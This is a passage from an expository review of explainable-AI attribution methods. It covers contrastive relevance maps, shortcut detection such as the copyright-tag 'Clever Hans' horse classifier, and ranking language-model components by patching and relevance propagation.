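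Sixt and colleagues report that contrastive LRP gives results similar to the tiny difference between their maps for "Persian cat" and "King Charles spaniel". They add that contrastive Excitation Backprop changes only the last layer, and would become insensitive to the class again if the network had more fully connected layers below that layer. Zhang and colleagues also stopped at an intermediate layer instead of going back to the pixels, so the maps had fewer layers over which to converge.

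The remainder is small but informative. Gu and colleagues explained eight hidden units in VGG-16 for a photograph of a toyshop. Ordinary LRP gave almost identical maps for the units, while the contrastive version highlighted different toys, such as a lion, a gorilla and a panda. Covering the patch highlighted for one unit often lowered that unit's activation more than covering the patches highlighted for other units did.

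These successes mostly involve separate objects, and convolutions preserve differences between regions better than differences in detail. Gu and colleagues acknowledge that similar classes still get similar maps. To distinguish two species of bird, it seems safer to subtract one class's map from the other's using a method that does not converge, such as gradient times input or DeepLIFT, than to amplify the differences that remain after convergence.

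### Weighting the other classes by their probability

Wang and Wang (2022), in *Why Not Other Classes?*, propose a contrast that works with any backpropagation method. It subtracts a weighted average of the attributions for the other classes:

$$R_i^t - \sum_{s\neq t}\alpha_s R_i^s, \qquad \alpha_s = \frac{e^{z_s}}{\sum_{k\neq t}e^{z_k}}$$

The weights are the probabilities that softmax would give the other classes if the target class were left out. When the target is cat, dog gets a weight of 0.9997 and car gets 0.0003. With gradient times input, the result equals the attribution of the log-odds, so one backward pass is enough to compute the map. Wang and Wang describe this as equivalent to explaining the target's probability p, which is true up to the factor p(1 − p).

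They extend this equivalence to LRP on the grounds that LRP equals gradient times input in ReLU networks. That equality holds for the basic rule but not the positive-only rule. Under the positive-only rule, one could still subtract the weighted maps, but the result would no longer explain the probability, and the convergence would remain.

The alternatives are to subtract the average of the other classes or only the strongest one. In tests on 200 species of birds, Wang and Wang found that subtracting the average left Grad-CAM maps almost unchanged. Subtracting only the strongest class produced maps for the two leading classes that were exact negatives of each other and took no account of the third. In one photograph, a bird's head was evidence for both the leading class, groove-billed ani, and the third, shiny cowbird. Only the weighted version showed that the head favoured the cowbird.

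In their main experiment, they used Grad-CAM to explain VGG-16's two most probable classes for each image, keeping only images where the second class had a probability above 0.1. They then blurred each image, leaving only the regions with positive attributions sharp, or only those with negative ones. The table shows the second class's share of the two classes' combined probability. This share should rise in the positive columns and fall in the negative ones.

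| Data set | Before blurring | Positive regions kept: Grad-CAM | Positive: weighted | Negative regions kept: Grad-CAM | Negative: weighted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Birds | 0.290 | 0.406 | 0.776 | 0.418 | 0.137 |
| Aircraft | 0.307 | 0.617 | 0.826 | 0.352 | 0.145 |
| Food | 0.286 | 0.669 | 0.888 | 0.317 | 0.085 |
| Flowers | 0.285 | 0.539 | 0.805 | 0.369 | 0.110 |
| Cars | 0.279 | 0.552 | 0.830 | 0.405 | 0.102 |

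For birds, the regions that ordinary Grad-CAM marked as evidence against the second class helped that class slightly more than the regions marked as evidence for it. The weighted maps separated the two kinds of region well on every data set. The test favours the weighted maps because it measures almost exactly the quantity they explain, but it is also the right test for someone who wants to know what separates the two classes.

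A second experiment changed each pixel by at most 0.001 in the direction indicated by an explanation. On nine networks, the weighted version raised both the target's probability and the accuracy more than the logit's gradient or the other two contrasts did. The logit often rose without a matching gain in accuracy, as one would expect from Srinivas and Fleuret's argument.

Piland and colleagues apply the same three kinds of contrast to Grad-CAM but reach a different recommendation. With many classes, they prefer to subtract the average, because it varies less than a score dominated by the strongest rival. They consider it an advantage that the resulting maps match ordinary Grad-CAM on ImageNet. But if subtracting the average of 999 classes changes nothing, the map shows little about what separates one class from another, and its stability is not much use for that purpose.

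Their aim was partly different, though. They fine-tuned networks so that Grad-CAM highlighted the edges of the image while the predictions stayed accurate, and the version with the average resisted this manipulation much better than Grad-CAM. A logit difference cancels anything that such training adds equally to every logit. Raising a single logit still changes the difference, so the difference does not protect against that, although Piland and colleagues write that it does.

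### Removing a shared direction

CASE, the method of Williamson and colleagues, removes part of the gradient instead of subtracting a map. It takes the three classes that the network most often confuses with the target on validation images and averages their gradients at a convolutional layer. It then removes from the target's gradient $g_t$ the component that points in the direction of this average, $\bar g$:

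$$g_t^{\perp} = g_t - \frac{\langle g_t, \bar g\rangle}{\|\bar g\|^2}\,\bar g$$

Multiplying the activations by what remains, and setting negative totals to zero, gives the map.

CASE's attribution differs from an explanation of the logit difference. In the linear example, with dog as the only confused class, the cat gradient is (3, 1, 0) and the dog gradient is (3, −1, 1). Their inner product is 8 and the squared length of the dog gradient is 11, so CASE subtracts 8/11 of the dog gradient from the cat gradient. The remaining gradient is a direction in which the cat logit can rise without changing the dog logit. Multiplying it by the input gives 1.64, 1.73 and −0.73. Feature 2 moves to first place, but feature 1 keeps a large value although it does nothing to separate cat from dog.

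It also depends on anything added equally to all the logits. Adding 10x₃ to every logit changes the values to 0.60, 1.90 and 0.09. Feature 3 now appears to be weak evidence for cat, even though it still favours dog over cat and the probabilities haven't changed.

CASE passed the class test described earlier on all four networks and at DenseNet's final normalisation layer. This is limited support for the method, because subtracting evidence for competing classes reduces the overlap between their maps by construction. If cat and dog are each compared against the other, their difference maps are exact opposites, and their top features can't overlap unless scores are tied. The overlap test therefore can't show whether the evidence left after subtraction is correct.

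Williamson and colleagues also covered the highest-ranked 5 percent of pixels and measured how far the network's confidence in its prediction fell. On ConvNeXt-Large, CASE caused an average drop of 0.205, significantly more than Ablation-CAM (0.170) and LayerCAM (0.169). On DenseNet-201 and ResNet-50, it did not differ significantly from any other method. On VGG-19, its drop of 0.132 was smaller than those of LayerCAM (0.154) and Score-CAM (0.147). Williamson and colleagues write that Grad-CAM++ also beat CASE on VGG-19, but their table lists its drop as 0.102, the smallest of all.

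They suggest that covering evidence shared by several classes can lower confidence more than covering the evidence that sets one class apart. The linear example is consistent with this, since removing feature 1 lowered cat's probability by narrowing its lead over car. Contrasting a class with similar ones leaves out the evidence that rules out the remaining classes, while a removal test counts that evidence too.

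The projection could also fail if the target and contrast gradients were nearly parallel, because almost nothing would remain. Williamson and colleagues checked 4,774 maps and found none in which the remainder was less than a ten-thousandth of the original gradient. But a remainder of one thousandth would have passed this check and might still be mostly noise.

### Choosing the foil

Feature 2 is the strongest evidence for cat when the foil is dog, but when the foil is car, feature 1 contributes 8 of the 9 points that separate the logits. Both answers are correct, so a contrastive map is incomplete without the name of its foil. In the verb-form benchmark for transformers, "is" was the obvious foil for "are", but an image classifier with 1,000 classes has no obvious foil.

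The review *Unifying VXAI* (2025) lists research on class sensitivity that compares the most probable class with the least probable one, the predicted class with a random one, or the two classes in a binary task. A random or improbable foil is convenient for testing whether maps change at all, but a user learns little from it, because almost everything in a photograph of a beagle distinguishes it from a truck. The correct class is the natural foil after a misclassification, and the runner-up is usually the natural foil when the prediction was correct but uncertain. CASE uses frequently confused classes, which can miss the relevant foil because the network may give similar scores to a different pair for a particular image.

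*Contrastive Concept Importance* (Visser, Roberts and Hammer, July 2026) shows how an explanation changes with the choice of foil, the class the target is compared with. The paper ranks concepts, which are recurring patterns in the activations of a late layer, rather than pixels. Its method approximates those activations by non-negative combinations of ten concepts per target class, then applies integrated gradients to the difference between the target's logit and the foil's. If only a linear layer separates the concepts from the logits, this is the same as gradient times input.

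They also report the two parts of each difference separately. For cat and dog, the three features would look like this:

| | Feature 1 | Feature 2 | Feature 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Support for the cat logit | 6 | 1 | 0 |
| Suppression of the dog logit | −6 | 1 | −1 |
| Total | 0 | 2 | −1 |

The separate rows distinguish strong shared evidence, like feature 1, from a feature that affects neither class. The total is zero in both cases.

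Visser and colleagues used a ResNet-50 to compare "beagle" with "English foxhound", which the network often confuses with "beagle", and with "Rhodesian ridgeback", which it confuses with "beagle" less. Against the foxhound, several important beagle concepts raised both logits, so their contributions partly cancelled. One concept ranked much higher in this comparison than in the ordinary explanation of "beagle", but it favoured the foxhound. Against the ridgeback, more of the concepts clearly supported the beagle.

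They then deleted the two highest-ranked concepts for 202 pairs of classes. Deleting concepts chosen by the contrastive rankings changed the logit difference in the expected direction more than deleting concepts chosen by random rankings. The contrastive rankings also did better than ordinary importance rankings, especially at finding concepts that favoured the foil. In a further test with 12 target classes, the effect of a deletion was more specific to the chosen pair when the foil was less similar to the target. This is partly built in, because the difference between a beagle and a truck already includes all the evidence that the animal is a dog.

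The concepts only approximate the network's activations, so Visser and colleagues advise caution with the scores' exact sizes and put more trust in their order and direction. They also extracted the concepts from the target class alone. If the network recognises foxhounds by something that none of the ten beagle concepts captures, the comparison omits that evidence, and swapping the target and the foil could produce a different explanation of the same decision.

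## What have class-by-class rankings been used to find?

The best-known discovery from relevance maps is a flaw in a photo dataset. Researchers have since ranked words, hidden units and parts of language models in much the same way. These rankings are most convincing when someone also changed the highest-ranked feature and measured the effect on the prediction.

### A copyright tag as evidence for a horse

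In *Analyzing Classifiers*, Bach and colleagues used LRP to explain two classifiers on Pascal VOC 2007, a collection of 9,963 photographs that researchers used for years to compare image classifiers. The first was a deep network, and the second used Fisher vectors, an older technique that measures how small patches of an image differ from typical patches, averages the results into one long list of numbers, and passes the list to a linear classifier. For the second classifier, LRP divides the linear score among the entries of the list, then among the patches, and then equally among the pixels in each patch.

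The two classifiers recognised horses about equally well. Their average precision, which is highest when every horse scores above every other photograph, was 80.45 percent for the older Fisher-vector classifier and 81.60 percent for the network. Over all 20 classes the Fisher-vector classifier was far behind, at 59.99 percent against 72.12 percent, so its result for horses was unusually good.

The maps for the class "horse" suggested why. The network's relevance lay on the horse, while almost all of the other classifier's relevance lay on a copyright tag in the bottom-left corner. The same corner was bright in the average map over many horse photographs. About a fifth of the horse photographs carry such a tag, and it rarely appears in other photographs. Since the test photographs came from the same collection, relying on the tag raised the test score as well.

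*Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn* (Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues, 2019) reports two interventions. Cutting the tag out of horse photographs considerably weakened the Fisher-vector classifier's prediction but left the network's almost unchanged. Pasting the tag into a photograph of a Ferrari changed the Fisher-vector classifier's answer from "car" to "horse". The second result is stronger evidence, because cutting something out of a picture can lower a score for many reasons, while a tag that changes the answer to "horse" must count towards that class in particular.

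Researchers call such a classifier a Clever Hans predictor, after a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was reacting to unintended cues from people.

Bach and colleagues attribute the network's better behaviour partly to its depth and its training on many classes, which they think favour natural image features over copyright text. The comparison can't establish this, because the training data differed too. The network started from weights trained on ImageNet and was then trained further on Pascal VOC 2012, so it may have seen the copyright text less often.

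They also measured how much each classifier relied on an object's surroundings, by dividing the average relevance of pixels outside the labelled box by the average inside it. The ratio was generally higher for the Fisher-vector classifier, especially for boats and aeroplanes. In its maps for "boat", most of the relevance was on the water below the boat. Water is real evidence for a boat, unlike a copyright tag, but a classifier that depends on it will probably miss a boat on a trailer.

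### Sorting many maps at once

Nobody can inspect thousands of maps by eye. Lapuschkin and colleagues therefore introduced spectral relevance analysis (SpRAy), which groups the maps for one class by similarity. The program links each map to the maps most like it and stores the links in a matrix called the graph Laplacian. Suppose that maps 1 and 2 resemble each other, as do maps 3 and 4, with links of strength 1, and that only a weak link of strength 0.1 joins maps 2 and 3. The matrix is

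$$\begin{pmatrix} 1 & -1 & 0 & 0\\ -1 & 1.1 & -0.1 & 0\\ 0 & -0.1 & 1.1 & -1\\ 0 & 0 & -1 & 1\end{pmatrix}$$

and its eigenvalues are 0, 0.10, 2.00 and 2.10. Two eigenvalues near zero followed by a wide gap indicate two groups.

SpRAy found four groups among the Fisher-vector classifier's horse maps. In one, relevance lay on the horse and rider, and in another, on wooden hurdles and other riding equipment. The remaining two both showed the copyright tag, one in portrait photographs and one in landscape. These two probably separated because the tag sits in a different place in each format, so different groups can reflect the same kind of evidence.

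SpRAy also found a shortcut in the network that had not used the tag. The network accepts only square images, so the software padded the photographs at their borders. In aeroplane photographs the padding mostly continued a plain blue sky, and the network had learned to use the padding as evidence for "aeroplane". Changing the padding method strongly affected the network's output, which confirms the finding. The researchers had missed this shortcut when they looked through maps for all 20 classes by hand.

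*Finding and Removing Clever Hans* (2019) extends SpRAy with a score for how clearly the groups within a class separate, so that a person can start with the most suspicious classes. A high score is only a reason to inspect a class, because a separate group can be harmless, like the maps of horses with riders.

### Correcting the classifier

Many methods for removing a shortcut need labels showing which training images contain it. In the horse example, the labels would divide the images into four groups: horses with and without the tag, and other photographs with and without it. Delzer and Bender (2026), in *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans*, tested whether SpRAy can supply these labels. They compared five correction methods on image collections with little training data and a very strong shortcut. Four of the methods need group labels,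 and Delzer and Bender ran each of these four twice, once with the true labels and once with labels from SpRAy.

Two of the methods, P-ClArC and RR-ClArC, look for a direction in the network's hidden activations that signals the shortcut. P-ClArC suppresses the component of every image's activations along that direction, and RR-ClArC retrains the network with a penalty on its local sensitivity to the direction. An older method outside the comparison, Right for the Right Reasons, uses attributions more directly by penalising large ones in regions that an expert considers irrelevant.

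Methods that use explanations generally did better than the two that do not. The most consistent one, counterfactual knowledge distillation, adds training images that a program has altered just enough to change the classifier's prediction. It does not use attribution maps. Bender had helped develop this method, which is a reason to want an independent replication.

SpRAy had difficulty when the features were complex or when very few images broke the link between the shortcut and the class. This is a serious limitation, because a network is most likely to learn a shortcut when almost every training image contains it. It was also hard to choose settings for the correction methods, because so few validation images broke the link.

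### Diagnoses from medical images

Shortcuts also occur in medicine. Delzer and Bender describe a network that detected pneumonia on chest X-rays by relying on markers specific to each hospital. The markers helped because pneumonia was more common at some hospitals than at others. Other networks recognised cancer by staining patterns typical of one laboratory or scanner.

A map can show that a network relied on a hospital marker, because the marker lies outside the lungs. Reliance on a staining pattern is harder to detect, because the stain covers the same pixels as the tissue. A map that highlights the tissue looks reasonable whether the network used the shape of the cells or their colour. To tell which it used, one would have to change the colour without changing the shapes.

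For the brain scans that Sixt and colleagues mentioned, maps that hardly change with the class may be good enough to find the regions that the network uses. But if the maps for "Alzheimer's disease" and "healthy" are nearly the same, a doctor can't tell whether a highlighted region counted for or against the disease. At the least, one should explain both diagnoses for the same scan. Explaining the difference between their logits with a rule that keeps negative relevance would show more directly which way each region counted.

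### Words that mark a topic

*What is relevant in a text document?* applied LRP to 20 Newsgroups, a collection of posts from online discussion groups. It compared a linear classifier that weights word counts with a convolutional network that takes word vectors as input. Both classified about 80 percent of the 7,532 test posts correctly.

The study ranked the words for each topic by attributing that topic's logit to the words in every test post, whichever group the post came from, and listing the 30 words with the highest relevance. The network's list for the space group begins with "spacecraft" and "orbit", and its list for the medical group begins with "symptoms" and "treatments". Some words on the network's lists never occurred in the training posts. The network could still use them because their vectors resemble those of words it was trained on, but the linear classifier ignores unknown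 words.

In the linear classifier's list for the space group, "pat" is 7th, "henry" 13th and "nicho" 20th. In the training posts, 79 percent of the 201 occurrences of "henry" were in the space group, and "nicho" appeared in only nine posts, all from that group. Such names work much like the copyright tag. They identify the group through the people who post there, and would be of little use for other texts about space.

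In the medical list, "she" came 20th because a single post used it 18 times. The lists rank the highest individual values, so one unusual post can put a word on the list for a whole topic. Averaging over posts would make this less likely.

The study concludes that the network is better suited to identifying relevant words. This conclusion is about the two classifiers, not LRP. "Henry" ranks high because the linear classifier gives it a large weight, so the list, though strange, correctly explains that classifier.

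The word-deletion tests used 4,963 posts of at least 100 words and deleted up to 50 words from each by setting their vectors to zero. They covered only the networks:

| Posts | Class explained | Words deleted first | Effect on accuracy if the ranking is good |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correctly classified | True topic | Highest relevance | Falls |
| Misclassified | True topic | Lowest relevance | Rises |
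| Misclassified | Wrongly predicted topic | Highest relevance | Rises |

LRP had the largest effect in all three tests, ahead of squared derivatives and random deletion. In the second test, squared derivatives did worse than random deletion. Squared derivatives are never negative, so the lowest-ranked words mostly had no influence, whereas LRP identified words that counted against the true topic.

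The two tests on misclassified posts are more informative about class-by-class ranking. They show that LRP can find the words that count against the right class and the words that support the wrong one. However, they confirm rankings only within individual posts, not the lists for whole topics. No one has tested whether the linear classifier's accuracy depends on names like "henry".

### Ranking hidden units

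Relevance propagation can also stop at a hidden layer, to rank that layer's units instead of the input features. In the small network with two inputs, the basic rule gives h₁ and h₂ relevances of 2 and 2 for class A, and −1 and 4 for class B. Setting h₁ to zero raises logit B by 1, and setting h₂ to zero lowers it by 4. The relevances equal the leave-one-out scores because the logits are linear in the last hidden layer. In earlier layers, relevance can fail to predict the effect of removing a unit, for the same reasons as with pixels.

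In a convolutional layer, one usually sums a channel's relevance over all positions. The ranked features can also be patterns that a program extracts from the activations, such as the concepts that separated beagles from foxhounds.

An ordinary relevance map mixes the contributions of all these units. *From Attribution Maps to Human-Understandable Explanations through Concept Relevance Propagation* (2022) gives bird photographs as an example. The bird's head appears important in every map, but the maps do not show which properties of the head mattered. Concept relevance propagation separates the contributions. It starts from a class as usual, keeps only the relevance of chosen hidden units, sets the rest to zero, and continues down to the input. For the small network, the basic rule gives these relevances for x₁ and x₂:

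| Relevance that passes through | Class A | Class B |
|---|---|---|
| h₁ | 4, −2 | −2, 1 |
| h₂ | 1, 1 | 2, 2 |
| Both | 5, −1 | 0, 3 |

The map through h₁ for class B is the map for class A multiplied by −½. With any rule whose proportions do not depend on the class, the map through a single unit has the same pattern for every class, and the class determines only the sign and the total. The pattern shows which inputs the unit responded to. A search for what distinguishes two classes should therefore start by ranking the units for each class, then use the separate maps to see what the important units respond to.

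### Which parts of a language model matter

A language model assigns a logit to every token that could come next, so each token is a class. Researchers often want to rank a model's components, such as attention heads and feed-forward blocks. A common test sentence is "When Anna and Tom went to the shop, Tom gave a drink to", which should continue with "Anna". The score to explain is the logit for "Anna" minus the logit for "Tom".

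Activation patching measures one component's effect by intervention. It runs the model on this sentence and on a counterfactual one in which the other name is correct. It then repeats the first run with one component's activation copied from the second, and records how much the score changes. Jantsch, Koh and colleagues (2026) explain in *Layer-wise Target Propagation* that this captures a component's indirect effects through later layers, which its direct contribution to the logit does not include. But patching needs a separate forward pass for each component.

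Attribution patching estimates all the effects with one backward pass. If a component has activation $h$ in the first run and $h'$ in the counterfactual run, and $D$ is the logit difference, its score is

$$(h - h')\,\frac{\partial D}{\partial h}$$

This is gradient times input with the counterfactual run as the reference. Like ordinary gradient times input, it becomes inaccurate when the gradient changes between the two runs.

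Relevance patching replaces the derivative with a modified one based on LRP rules. *RelP* (2025) tested it on eight models with up to 7 billion parameters, using 100 sentences like the one above. Relevance patching's scores correlated better with activation patching's scores than attribution patching's did. The improvement was clearest for the outputs of feed-forward blocks and for the residual stream, the running total that skip connections carry through the network.

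Agreement on single components does not guarantee a good ranking of many. The Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark (MIB) tests whole rankings. It keeps the $k$ highest-ranked components and replaces the activations of all the others with values from the counterfactual run. If $D_k$ is the resulting logit difference, $D_0$ the difference with every component replaced and $D_{\text{all}}$ the difference in the intact model, the score is

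$$\frac{D_k - D_0}{D_{\text{all}} - D_0}$$

The benchmark plots this score against the share of components kept and calls the area under the curve CPR. A higher CPR is better. In *Matryoshka Attribution*, Arora, Acharya and colleagues (2026) compared many methods on 12 model-task pairs. The tasks include names like those above, arithmetic and multiple-choice questions.

The table gives average scores on the validation examples. The ranked components were attention heads, feed-forward blocks and the input. The right-hand column shows a second measure, compactness, which gives better scores to small sets of components whose output still favors the correct token.

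| Method | CPR | Compactness |
|---|---|---|
| Random order | about 0.25 | – |
| Gradient times input | 0.46 | 0.15 |
| RelP | 0.72 | 0.26 |
| Integrated gradients, 10 steps | 1.30 | 0.47 |
| AttnLRP | 1.32 | 0.43 |
| Matryoshka Attribution | 2.06 | 0.48 |

RelP is better than gradient times input on average but far behind AttnLRP. On the two-name sentences with GPT-2 small, it scored 0.25, no better than a random order, even though *RelP* had found good agreement with activation patching for that model. This may be because a correlation can be high when most components have roughly the right score, while a single essential component ranked near the bottom can keep the test result poor until that component is restored. Arora and colleagues found that the weaker gradient-based methods disagreed with their own mainly about feed-forward blocks.

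Activation patching did not give the best rankings either. On the test examples, its better version trailed Matryoshka Attribution by 0.92, while AttnLRP trailed by 0.74. Patching one component at a time reveals little about which components work well together, just as leave-one-out scores can be a poor guide to the effect of removing many words. So closer agreement with activation patching, which RelP was designed to achieve, does not necessarily produce a better ranking of sets.

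Matryoshka Attribution gives each component an adjustable score and learns its ranking by intervening on many components at once. At every training step, it picks a random number $k$, mostly keeps the $k$ components with the highest scores, and partly or wholly replaces the others with counterfactual activations. It then adjusts the scores by gradient descent so that the model still gives the original answer. After about 500 steps, the scores rank the components for every value of $k$.

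The learned ranking leads in CPR partly because its training optimises almost the same quantity as the benchmark measures. Arora and colleagues point out that CPR can exceed 1, since removing components that favour the wrong answer makes the logit difference larger than in the intact model. They also point out that most of the area comes from large sets, which is why a random order still gets about 0.25. In compactness, the learned ranking is only slightly ahead of integrated gradients. It also describes a whole task, while AttnLRP can explain a single prediction.

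In Llama 3.1 8B, the same two attention heads ranked high for subtraction, addition and calculating with months. The ranking from one of these tasks also worked well for choosing components for another, which is better evidence of a shared mechanism than similar rankings alone.

### Changing relevance while a model writes

Attribution is now used to control models as well as to inspect them. *Playing the Network Backward* points out that faults in the maps can then become faults in the procedures that rely on them. In *Mitigating Multimodal LLMs Hallucinations via Relevance Propagation at Inference Time* (May 2026), Allouche and Keshet used relevance to reduce hallucinations in models that answer questions about images or sounds. Such models sometimes describe objects that are not there, and Allouche and Keshet found that this often happens when the image tokens receive little relevance compared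 with the text.

Their method is called LIME, like an older and unrelated explanation method. Each time the model is about to produce a token, LIME uses AttnLRP to explain that token's logit. It then adjusts the keys and values in the attention blocks to reduce the loss

$$-\frac{1}{|P|}\sum_{i\in P}\log\frac{e^{R_i/\tau}}{\sum_k e^{R_k/\tau}}$$

where $P$ is the set of image tokens, $R_i$ is the relevance of token $i$, $k$ runs over all the image and text tokens, and τ is a constant. The loss falls as relevance moves from the text to the image. A second term penalises changes to the model's predicted probabilities. LIME takes seven optimisation steps, produces the token, and discards the adjustments before the next one. The model's weights never change.

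On POPE, a benchmark of yes-or-no questions about whether an object is in a picture, LIME raised LLaVA-1.5-7B's average accuracy from 79.8 to 87.9 percent. The best earlier training-free method reached 87.0 percent. On another benchmark, the share of LLaVA's descriptions that mentioned a nonexistent object fell from 52 to 42.7 percent. The share of real objects mentioned also fell, from 75.2 to 72 percent, so part of the gain may come from mentioning fewer objects. With LIME, two other models hallucinated less and mentioned slightly more real objects.

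LIME also raised the accuracy of Qwen2-Audio from 56.2 to 63.4 percent on questions about whether a recording contains a randomly chosen sound.

The most surprising result is that relevance became more concentrated on the object in question, even though the loss, taken alone, is lowest when all image tokens have the same relevance. In LLaVA, the share of image relevance inside the object's box rose from 27 to 35 percent, compared with 37 percent for a version given the object's location. Allouche and Keshet attribute the shift to the model itself, whose relevance is easier to change in regions that bear on the question.

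They also argue that LIME can only redistribute relevance, since LRP conserves it, but AttnLRP's softmax rule loses relevance. Some of the rise in the image's share of LLaVA's relevance, from 10 to 17 percent, could therefore come from larger losses on the text side.

The improved answers show that the adjustments work, but they are weaker evidence that relevance measures how much a model relies on the image. The main experiments compare LIME with methods that do not use relevance. Running the same optimisation with another score, such as gradient times input, would show how much the choice of AttnLRP matters. LIME also explains only the token the model is about to produce. For a yes-or-no question, the difference between the logits for "yes" and "no" seems a better target.
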